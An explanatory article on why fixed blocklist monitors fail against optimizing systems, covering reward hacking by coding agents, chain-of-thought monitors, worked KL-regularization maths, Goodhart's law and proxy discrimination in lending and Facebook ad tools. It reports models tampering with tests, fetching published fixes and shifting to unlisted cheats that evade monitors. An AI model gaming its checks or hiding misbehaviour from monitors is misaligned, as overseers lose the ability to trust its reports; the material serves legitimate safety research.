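# Why enumerated blocklists fail as monitors of optimizing systems

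## What is a blocklist monitor, and what does it mean for a system to optimize?

A blocklist monitor compares what a system reads, writes or does with a fixed list of forbidden items, and raises an alarm, blocks or applies a penalty when one appears. Swear-word filters in online games and many office web filters work this way. Such a monitor takes few resources to run, anyone can read the list, and two people who apply it to the same text get the same answer. But when some process also keeps selecting whatever behaviour of the system scores best, the behaviour tends to drift toward forms that reach the same result and are missing from the list. Researchers have seen this problem in hiring models, comment sections, coding agents and the training of language models.

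The US standards agency NIST defines a blocklist as "a documented list of specific elements that are blocked, per policy decision". Its definition of an *allowlist* is the same, except that "allowed" replaces "blocked". An item nobody foresaw gets past a blocklist but not an allowlist, which permits only the items listed.

A list of banned words is a familiar example of a blocklist. A YouTube channel owner can list words and phrases that should not appear in comments. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, the filter also matches terms that closely resemble the listed ones.

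A blocklist can also cover a system's inputs. For example, a bank building a credit-scoring model may withhold applicants' race and sex from the model, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The Alan Turing Institute warns in *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* that permitted features, such as a postal code or school, may still correlate with the missing attribute. Features that do are called proxies.

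Blocklists for AI agents, language models that act by running commands and opening files, often forbid particular tool calls. For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write "deny" rules for particular commands. The software around the model enforces these rules, so a matching command does not run, regardless of what the model writes.

The most recent use of blocklists is to check a model's own reasoning for misbehaviour. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls by the standard name, chain of thought (CoT). In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the CoT did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The crudest CoT monitor is a program that searches the reasoning for any of a fixed set of strings.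 *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this a regex monitor.

### What it means to optimize

A system optimizes when its behaviour is selected for scoring well on an objective. A training algorithm, a search procedure or a person with a goal can do the selecting. The system itself doesn't have to want anything.

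Reinforcement learning has the most explicit score. A model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward attempts become more likely. The scoring program can also subtract a penalty from the reward. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model this way for 160 steps. At each step the model made sixteen attempts at each of sixteen programming tasks, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the others at the same task.

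Suppose that four of the sixteen attempts at one task pass the tests and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a passing attempt is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average and a failing one about 0.6 below it. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those distances. If two of the passing attempts solved the problem and the other two tampered with the tests, training reinforces all four equally.

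In this way, training reinforces reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing the task the designer meant. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a game-playing program whose boat circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race, and coding agents that write the expected test results directly into their programs. Some shortcuts get more reward than honest work. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), about 60% of a coding model's training attempts passed the tests. The model fetched an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, which is the kind of modest advantage that training can amplify.

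Optimization pressure is how strongly the selection favours higher-scoring behaviour over what the system would otherwise do. Its effects can take a while to show. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Lu and colleagues trained cheated in none of its attempts at a set of held-out tasks. With no countermeasure in place, cheating in training stayed rare for some 50 steps, took off at around step 72, and by the end the model cheated in 83% of its attempts at the held-out tasks. (The researchers had primed the model beforehand with 3,000 examples of cheating, so the 83% is no guide to how often an ordinary model would do it. The delay is the interesting part.)

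A predictor fitted to data also optimizes, even though it makes no attempts and earns no reward. The fitting procedure adjusts the predictor until its outputs match the known outcomes in past records as closely as possible, using any feature that helps. Rogero gives a medical example from Zech and colleagues, whose models were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans. Although no adversary was involved, the models picked up on which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

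People who adapt to a platform's rules do the selecting themselves. A commenter who notices that a message never appeared can reword it and try again, and others can copy the wording that got through. Their objective is for readers to see the comment, even though nobody computes a score. People can also guess what is on the list and why, which gives them an advantage over a fitting procedure.

### Four uses of a list, and which of them feed back

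The same blocklist can be used to remove inputs, block outputs, alert a person, or subtract a penalty from a training reward. How well the monitor works over time depends on whether its verdicts affect the process that shapes the system.

A blocklist that removes inputs does so before fitting starts, so it never raises an alarm and the fitting procedure gets no feedback from it. The procedure still selects for accuracy, using the inputs that remain.

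The effect of blocking an output depends on who or what learns of the block. If YouTube blocks a person's live chat message, that person can notice and rephrase it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that blocked certain commands during reinforcement learning and showed the model which action was off limits. The model could then try something else within the same attempt. The reward also provided feedback, because it depended on finishing the task, and any attempt that found another way to finish would score higher than those that gave up.

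An alert sent to a person affects the system least directly. YouTube, for example, holds ordinary comments that match the blocklist for up to 60 days while the channel's owner decides whether to approve them. If the owner only rules on individual comments, commenters learn little from the list except that a message is missing. In AI development, though, engineers can make the alerts part of the objective by retraining a model until the alerts stop, or by releasing whichever version triggered the fewest.

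Discarding flagged training data also feeds the monitor's output back into training, and it can increase cheating. In one of their runs, Lu and colleagues removed every task on which a detector had flagged an attempt as suspicious. By step 55, this rule had removed 251 of the 256 tasks. Over the whole run, the model cheated on 45% of attempts, compared with 37% in the run with no countermeasure.

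A penalty feeds back by design. Skaf and colleagues set the reward to

reward = task reward − CoT penalty

with a further deduction for very short responses. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. In their multiplication experiment the penalty for *n* forbidden strings from the first list was 1 − e^(−0.2*n*), which is 0.18 for one string and 0.63 for five. So a correct answer whose reasoning contained five forbidden strings earned 0.37, and a correct answer whose reasoning contained none earned 1. Training favours the second over the first, and nothing in the formula cares how the reasoning came to be free of those strings.

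Feedback doesn't always ruin a monitor, according to evidence from Lu and colleagues. In one run, they penalized a coding agent whenever a language model that read its reasoning and code raised an alarm. After step 67, this monitor flagged fewer than 1% of the cheats. In another run, they based the penalty on checks of the code and its behavior when run, and cheating over the whole run stayed at 0.14%. Neither monitor was a list of words, so the comparison can't settle anything about word lists, but it does show that knowing a monitor's flags are penalized isn't enough to predict the outcome.

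Developers don't always know which of these uses applies to them. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. Feedback can also reach the CoT indirectly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes "feedback spillover", in which penalizing only a model's final answers also changes its written reasoning. A developer who uses a list only to read the CoT, and never penalizes a match, may therefore still see fewer matches because of a penalty applied elsewhere.

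### The item on the list and the thing it stands for

An item on a blocklist usually stands in for what the list's owner actually cares about, which is harder to write down. A channel owner bans a word to stop abuse, a bank withholds race to prevent discrimination, and a training team blocks a command so that the model will solve the problem instead of looking up the answer.

Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code that a deny rule matches the text of a command in the form the model usually writes it. The rule doesn't match if the same program is started with a differently written command, so it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic points users to a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is written. The sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can reach.

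The mismatch causes two kinds of error. A harmless comment can contain a listed word, for instance when somebody quotes an insult to complain about it. These false alarms are a nuisance, and sometimes a serious one. But optimization mostly increases the opposite error, in which unwanted behaviour contains no listed item, because that behaviour can score well without being flagged.

A blocklist's coverage is the share of a system's unwanted behaviour before optimization that the list catches. Suppose engineers review 10,000 attempts by a coding agent before training, find 100 cheats, and write a list that catches 99 of them. The list's coverage is 99%, which is excellent by most standards.

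The 99% catch rate applies to a mixture of 99 cheats in listed forms and one in an unlisted form, and training can change that mixture. Suppose that after training the agent cheats 1,000 times in 10,000 attempts, and 990 of those cheats take the unlisted form. The same list now catches 10 of the 1,000 cheats, or 1%. The monitor readout, which is the number of alarms the monitor reports, has dropped from 99 to 10. Someone who watches only the alarms would conclude that cheating had fallen by about 90%, when it had risen tenfold.

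These numbers are made up, and training may not go that way. The missing form might be harder to carry out or not work at all. Coverage can also be undefined when engineers would most like to know it. The model that Lu and colleagues trained didn't cheat on the held-out tasks before reinforcement learning, so those attempts included no cheats to test a list on.

A blocklist monitor's coverage, measured before a system is optimized, may or may not hold afterward. The Qwen Team, the group at the Chinese company Alibaba that builds the Qwen models, has seen both outcomes. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team began with the standard protections, which remove the links and labels in a code repository that could lead a model to the published fix. Many new ways of cheating emerged later in training. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository link with one of several network keywords.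 This broader rule was still a blocklist, but when team members read through the model's attempts by hand, they found the cheating effectively gone.

*The Verification Horizon* describes training that penalized attempts matching a set of suspicious patterns, with an automated reviewer looking for new tricks between rounds so that the set could grow. Across three benchmarks, the average share of attempts that triggered the monitor was 37.8% for the model trained without it and 1.3% for the model trained with it. The reviewer makes it more plausible that cheating declined. But the 1.3% counts only what the monitor detected, and the paper's "clean" solutions are those that passed the tests without triggering the monitor. A cheat that passed the tests and matched none of the patterns would count as clean.

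## Why does optimization find what the list leaves out?

The best-known argument that patching a system with penalties fails is the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, set out in the entry of that name on Arbital, a website of explainers about AI alignment. A system picks option X because X scores best on its objective, and its programmers, who dislike X, add a penalty that covers it. The next-best option is then likely to be a close relative of X that differs just enough to avoid the penalty, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too.

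Arbital describes an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to another drug. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize any AI that forces drugs on people, so it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign. Each patch works only until the AI becomes more capable and has more options.

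According to Arbital, the pattern should recur when three conditions hold. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that it keeps searching after one answer is blocked. The programmers must be unable to write down exactly what they value. And there must be too many options for anyone to check all those similar to the blocked one. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this last condition. If a rule bans the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and see that none works almost like it.

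Around 1982, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament and found an advantage in swapping damaged warships with ships held in reserve. The tournament's directors changed the rules to make the swap slower. Lenat reported that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted that it mattered much. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize something and then rule out the bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many other reasons. This prediction about developers has held up poorly. The previous section described training runs with this design, which subtract a penalty for listed patterns from a task reward,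 though the systems are far less capable than the ones discussed on the Arbital page.

### Could a system learn the rule behind the patches?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, replied that the patches carry information. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. A person who had heard three complaints would stop breaking vases. Armstrong suggested giving a learning system many patches and having it work out what they have in common, so that the rule it learns also covers cases nobody listed.

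He didn't present this as a solution. *Emergency learning*, the proposal his reply builds on, describes the approach as "not certain to work by any means". It also says the approach is much safer for preventing extreme actions than for governing behaviour in unusual situations. People can supply plenty of examples of an AI not taking over the world, but they have only a vague idea of what running it well would look like.

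The reply works only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the patches. For vases it probably is, since "don't break vases" is shorter than a list of colours. But "don't do anything the monitor flags" also fits every patch, and a system that learns this rule has only learned to avoid the monitor. The concept must also still make sense in situations unlike the examples. Armstrong later worked on this problem, and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he described "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down, as the ether did in physics. Finally, the learned rule has to affect the reward. If a system understands the rule but gets more reward by ignoring it, training will favour ignoring it.

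Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a nearly direct test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies to patients. A reward model (a network fitted to people's preferences, here those of clinical psychologists) scored each reply. During training, a second language model read samples of the replies and listed twenty undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, such as stacking several questions into one.

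To improve the reward model, the researchers then built about 15,000 pairs of replies, each setting a high-scoring reply with none of these habits against a reply with at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, retrained the reward model and trained the counsellor again. As before, the counsellor's score kept rising while its results on an outside benchmark improved and then declined. This time the second language model found mostly different habits. The reward model seems to have learned from the added pairs without learning a general rule against empty tricks. This was one experiment in one domain, and a more varied set of pairs might do better.

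Learned detectors do generalize to similar kinds of reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured how well a detector trained on one kind recognizes another. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a hacked response above a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on flattering the user and tested on padding the answer, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. When one of the two kinds was gaming a coding task, they scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

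Learning from patches can therefore raise a list's coverage, perhaps by a lot. The benefit depends on what optimization does with the cheats the list still misses.

### What a list subtracts and what pressure adds

The effect has a standard formula. A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output. Call the starting policy p0 and the trained policy p. A common form of reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting one, so it maximizes

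average reward − β × KL(p, p0)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y)/p0(y)) over the new policy's outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, differentiate with respect to p(y), and set the result to zero:

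r(y) − β × (ln(p(y)/p0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where r(y) is the reward for output y. Since β and λ are the same for every output, this rearranges to

p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This formula holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

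The rescaling cancels out in a comparison of two outputs, a and b. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to write

ln(p(a)/p(b)) = ln(p0(a)/p0(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The same equation works for cheating as a whole against honest work as a whole. Suppose that a share q of attempts are cheats before training, that every cheat earns C and that all honest work earns H. Without a list, the log-odds of cheating after training (the logarithm of the ratio of cheating to honest work) are

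ln(q/(1 − q)) + (C − H)/β

Now add a list with coverage c and a penalty heavy enough to all but eliminate the listed cheats. Only the unlisted share, q(1 − c), still earns C, and the log-odds become

ln(q(1 − c)/(1 − q)) + (C − H)/β

With coverage c, the list lowers the log-odds by ln(1/(1 − c)). The reduction is 4.6 at 99% coverage and 6.9 at 99.9%, and each further nine adds 2.3.

This reduction doesn't depend on β. But if the unlisted cheats get more reward than honest work, the other term, (C − H)/β, grows without limit as β shrinks. Enough optimization pressure will therefore outweigh this reduction for any list whose coverage is below 100%.

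Without that reward, a list works as its owner expects. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a target policy for a chatbot that must never curse, in which every string with a curse has probability zero and all other strings keep their relative probabilities. If 10% of a model's attempts are cheats and a filter of this kind removes 99% of them, about 0.1% of the remaining attempts are cheats, and nothing raises that share afterwards.

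### A worked example

Before training, a coding agent might work honestly in 90% of its attempts, cheat in a listed form in 9.9% and cheat in an unlisted form in 0.1%. Honest work gets a reward of 0.6, perhaps because it passes six tests out of ten. A cheat gets 1, but the penalty reduces the reward for a listed cheat to 0.

At β = 0.1, honest work gets a weight of 0.9 × e^6, or about 363. The unlisted cheats get 0.001 × e^10, about 22, and the listed ones get 0.099 × e^0, about 0.1. Cheating therefore makes up about 6% of attempts (22 / 385). Without the list, every cheat earns 1, so cheating has a weight of 0.1 × e^10, about 2,203, and makes up 86% of attempts.

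| Pressure | Cheating without the list | Cheating with the list | Attempts that trigger the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 9.9% |
| β = 0.2 | 45% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 6% | 0.03% |
| β = 0.05 | 99.7% | 77% | 0.00002% |

The list reduces cheating at every level of pressure. At β = 0.2, it has cut cheating from 10% to 1.4%, the lowest rate for any value of β in this example. Beyond that point, more pressure increases cheating while the alarms continue to fall.

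Slightly more than doubling the optimization pressure is enough to cancel the list's effect. With the list in place, cheating returns to 86% once β falls from 0.1 to about 0.046.

A heavier penalty would hardly help. If a listed cheat earned −10 instead of 0, the rate of cheating at β = 0.1 would fall from 5.74% to 5.72%, because the listed cheats have almost disappeared already. Better coverage would help much more. At β = 0.05, a list with 99.9% coverage would limit cheating to 25%, and one with 99.99% coverage would limit it to 3%.

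The formula contains only reward and starting probability, not similarity. Near copies of a banned strategy tend to do well because they often earn high reward and have a non-negligible starting probability. They work for the same reason as the original, and a model that produces the original will sometimes produce a variant. A very different strategy with the same reward and starting probability would do equally well, so "nearest" is a little misleading.

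The values of β in the table are mild compared with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. At that value, a reward gap of 0.4 adds 400 to the log-odds of cheating, while a list that misses only one cheat in a million subtracts 14. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work drops the KL term altogether. The term only restrains the pull toward the highest-reward outcomes, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to reward maximization itself.

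However, the formula describes the end point of perfect optimization. A real training run can stop well short of that point, so the formula shows the direction of the optimization pressure but gives little idea of how far a particular run will get.

### What if the unlisted cheats are rare, or pay less?

The example makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: that unlisted forms of cheating exist, that the model has some chance of producing them, and that they earn as much reward as the listed ones.

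If no unlisted forms exist, coverage is 100% and the reduction in log-odds is infinite. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a testbed for studying reward hacking, comes close to this case. It subtracted a flat penalty whenever it detected hacking, and the model's true reward recovered and kept improving. But its methods relied on some access to the true reward, or to whether the model was hacking. Most developers who write a list do so because they lack that access.

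An unlisted form with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies. Language models normally give every string at least a tiny probability, so a true zero is rare. But training can only reinforce what the model tries. The coding model that Lu and colleagues trained made 40,960 attempts. A form with a starting probability of 0.001 would appear about 41 times, even if training never made it more likely. A one-in-a-million form would have only a 4% chance of appearing even once.

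The size of the cheat's reward matters most. Suppose the unlisted cheat earns 0.8, which halves its advantage over honest work. Cheating then makes up about 0.8% of outputs at β = 0.1, 6% at β = 0.05 and 77% at β = 0.025. With half the advantage, β must also be halved to produce the same rate of cheating. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general condition for two outputs to end up equally likely. Applied here, the unlisted cheat overtakes honest work when its extra reward, divided by β, exceeds 6.8, the natural logarithm of the initial 900-to-1 odds in favor of honest work.

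If the unlisted cheat earns the same reward as honest work, honest work stays 900 times as common however strong the pressure, and cheating settles at about 0.1%. If the cheat earns less, stronger pressure makes cheating rarer. At a reward of 0.5, cheating falls to 0.015% at β = 0.05. A list can then be enough, as discussed in the section on when lists suffice.

In coding, any solution that passes the tests earns a reward of 1, whether it is honest or a cheat. But an honest approach may pass only some of the time, while a cheat passes every time. In theory, training could select just the honest attempts that succeed. Dymetman argues that real models often can't represent such a selective policy, and that strong optimization pressure then favours whichever available policy succeeds most often. In one of his toy comparisons, a policy that is right 98% of the time eventually beats one that is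 right 93% of the time, although the second stays much closer to the ideal. By the same logic, training can favour a cheat that always passes over an honest approach that usually passes.

### Searching without any training

A developer can produce the same effect without changing the model, by generating *n* attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. With the rewards above, an unlisted cheat wins whenever at least one appears, because it scores 1 and nothing else scores more than 0.6. The chance of that is

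1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

which is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

Without the list, any cheat could win, and ten attempts would be enough for a 65% chance. So finding a cheat takes roughly a hundred times as many attempts when the list has 99% coverage. That is a real obstacle if each attempt is slow or expensive, but much less of one if a computer can make thousands overnight. The winning attempt almost never contains a listed item, since a listed cheat can win only if all *n* attempts are listed cheats.

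The same calculation applies to a group of people trying to get a message past a filter. If each new wording has one chance in a thousand of getting through, a thousand independent tries will probably produce one that works, and everyone else can copy it.

### Goodhart's law and objectives that leave things out

The broader principle is Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later generalized this to say that any measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. For a blocklist, the measure is the number of alarms.

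Goodhart's law doesn't establish how quickly optimization makes a measure unreliable, or that it always does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the effect depends on how common extreme values are. If very large values of the true goal are more common than very large gaps between the measure and the goal, optimizing the measure remains useful. As extreme gaps become more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worked example, optimization changes from useful to harmful at β = 0.2. Fewer alarms accompany less cheating up to that point and more cheating beyond it.

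Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about incomplete objectives. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective they give a machine includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four stand at 5, the total is 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system does best by raising those two to 7.1 each and letting the other two drop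 to zero. Its score on that objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The theorems generalize this. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The loss to people can also be made as large as one likes, provided that more of each attribute is always better, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example broke the last condition by setting the floor at zero, so the loss there stopped at 5.9.

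A task reward with a blocklist attached is also an incomplete objective. It includes the score and the listed items, but not the harm from unlisted ones. The theorem applies when an unlisted cheat raises the score by sacrificing something valuable, such as working code. It does not apply to unlisted behaviour that leaves the score no higher.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, even though a designer can usually patch any one failure after spotting it. They prove a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must specify before one turns out to be attainable. For a coding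 agent, they suggest terabytes for the first quantity and perhaps millions or billions for the second.

The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and Armstrong's reply denies this. Marklund and colleagues also consider agents that generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This argument doesn't cover rules that carry over from one group to another, so Armstrong's proposal remains open in theory. They also prove that even a crude objective can be useful when optimization pressure is limited, as it is at β = 0.2 in the table.

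A designer can also drop the assumption that the list is fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the objective can guarantee improvement, provided that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Baldo and colleagues tried something similar. Every five training steps, their second language model could add one penalty to a growing list, and a judge model applied the whole list to every reply. The counsellor's final score on the outside benchmark was 3.80, compared with 3.37 when it was trained without penalties.

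The list was still updated only after a habit had appeared. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With the growing list, the share rose in the same way at first, even though other penalties were already active. It began to fall only after the habit had been noticed and a penalty explicitly covered it.

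## Does withholding a protected attribute stop a model from using it?

Withholding a protected attribute does not reliably stop a model from using it. A model can often infer the attribute from the remaining inputs, and fitting will produce a model that does so if this improves the predictions. But withholding the attribute can also shrink the gap between groups considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy. The result depends mostly on how much the remaining inputs reveal about a person's group and how much the group helps to predict the outcome.

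### Redundant encoding and redlining

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) brought the idea of redundant encoding into the study of fair classification. An appendix titled "Catalog of Evils" lists ways to discriminate against a protected group. The bluntest is to test for membership and give members a worse outcome. Discrimination by redundant encoding replaces that explicit test with another that gives practically the same answer. This defeats "fairness through blindness", the paper's term for fairness through unawareness.

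Their best-known example is redlining, in which a lender denies or limits services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. The lender doesn't need to ask an applicant's race, because the address is enough. Refusing everyone in a neighbourhood disproportionately affects a group if its share there is higher than in the population as a whole, even if it isn't a majority there.

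A redlining lender presumably knows what the address stands for, but Dwork and colleagues point out that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognized it. They had online advertising in mind, where decisions may rest on years of a person's activity and information about group membership is spread across the record. They cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting the man's own stated preference would not have affected the prediction.

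### How weak proxies add up

A bank that worries about redlining can withhold the postal code as well as race. Weak proxies are harder to handle, because no single one looks worth removing. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives the example of visiting Pinterest, which was slightly correlated with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit is poor evidence of gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues.

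Suppose that two groups are equally large and that each of *k* features matches a person's group 60% of the time. Someone guesses the group by majority vote among the features. For an odd *k*, the guess is right with a probability of

the sum, over every *i* greater than *k*/2, of C(*k*, *i*) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(*k* − *i*)

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* features out of *k*. This gives 60% for one feature, about 85% for 25 and about 98% for 101. If a compliance team finds ten of the 101 features and deletes them, the vote is still right about 97% of the time. Deleting fifty leaves about 93%. To get back down to 85%, the team would have to delete 76.

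The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each group, so that one misleading feature doesn't make the others more likely to mislead. Real features overlap, as when a person's school and postal code give partly the same information, and 101 copies of one feature would predict no better than a single copy. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a majority of 101 would be right only about 73% of the time (by a normal approximation), and adding more features of the same kind would never raise that much above 74%. Overlap also makes deletion less effective, since removing ten of these features would leave the accuracy at about 73%.

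### Being able to infer a group and having a reason to use it

Even so, a model will not necessarily use the group. Fitting a model to predict an outcome favors reconstructing the group only if group membership helps predict that outcome. *Classification* claims only that if a classifier uses the attribute when it is available, then removing it leads the classifier to use a redundant encoding of the attribute in the other features.

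A lending example shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that 90% of one group repay their loans and 80% of the other do, and that the proxies have no bearing on repayment apart from what they reveal about the group. A model that is given the group predicts 90% and 80%, a gap of ten points. A model with only a guess at the group, right with probability *a*, does best to predict something nearer the overall average of 85%. The gap between the two groups' average predictions becomes

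10 × (2*a* − 1)² points

The factor 2*a* − 1 appears once because the model hedges its predictions and again because some of its guesses are wrong.

| Proxies | How often the majority is right | Gap that remains after withholding the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points |
| 25 | 85% | 4.8 points |
| 51 | 93% | 7.3 points |
| 91 | 97% | 9.0 points |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 points |

So withholding the attribute removes nearly all of the gap when one weak proxy remains, but hardly any when a hundred remain. If both groups repaid at the same rate, there would be no gap to remove, however well the proxies revealed the group.

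### The audit of Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A legal settlement created an unusual chance to test withholding on a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, called the source audience, and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from housing ads. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, employment and credit ads.

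Facebook's restricted tool, Special Ad Audiences, could not consider a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or "interested in" profile field. It could still consider country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook described the tool as relying on similarities in online behaviour and activity, which the list of excluded profile fields did not cover.

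Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools from outside Facebook. They built source audiences from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which list each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race. From each source audience they created one new audience with the ordinary tool and one with the restricted tool, each containing 1% of Facebook's US users. To measure the new audiences' gender and age, they ran the same plain ad for Google's search engine to both and read Facebook's statistics on who had seen it.

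When the source audience was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the restricted tool. (Elsewhere the paper puts the first figure at over 97%.) When the source was all men, men made up over 99% with the ordinary tool and over 95% with the restricted one. Switching the source from all men to all women moved the female share by roughly 95 points with the ordinary tool and 86 with the restricted one, so withholding gender and the other fields removed only about a tenth of the effect.

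Age followed the same pattern. With a source audience aged 18 to 24, the average age of the people reached was about 22 for both tools. With a source audience aged 65 and over, it was between 57 and 63. When the researchers mixed the youngest and oldest voters in different proportions, the average age rose in a very similar way with both tools.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it, so the researchers used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. They made lists of up to 900,000 Black or white voters in North Carolina, then checked how far the estimated reach of an audience fell when they excluded everyone on a list. In one example, excluding a list of white voters lowered the reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The list alone had a reach of 81,000, so about 46% of those 81,000 people must have been in the audience.

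When the source audience was Black voters, the restricted tool's audience contained 62.3% of the Black list and 12.3% of the white list, compared with 61.0% and 16.0% for the ordinary tool. When the source audience was white voters, the restricted tool's audience contained 35.8% of the white list and 10.4% of the Black list, compared with 42.0% and 16.9% for the ordinary tool. In both cases, the ratio between the two percentages was higher for the restricted tool. But when the researchers repeated the test with twenty source audiences for each race, the restricted tool's skew was slightly smaller overall. Both tools' audiences were also skewed by political party, but less than by race.

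The figures for race cover only the people in each audience who appeared on the North Carolina lists. Most did not, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results suggestive and draw no conclusion about an audience's overall racial make-up. The gender and age figures describe who saw the ad, so they include skew added by Facebook's delivery system, which selects the members of an audience who see it. Even with the ordinary tool, a source audience that was half men led to an ad audience of about 70% men. The comparison between the tools is fair because both used the same ad, but the absolute percentages are less informative.

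The researchers also tried a more natural source audience by posing as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They used Facebook's own employees, whom they found by generating millions of possible company email addresses. When they ran a job ad through the restricted tool, 88% of the people it reached were men, and 48% were men aged 25 to 34. With a random set of Americans as the source, those shares were 54% and 15%.

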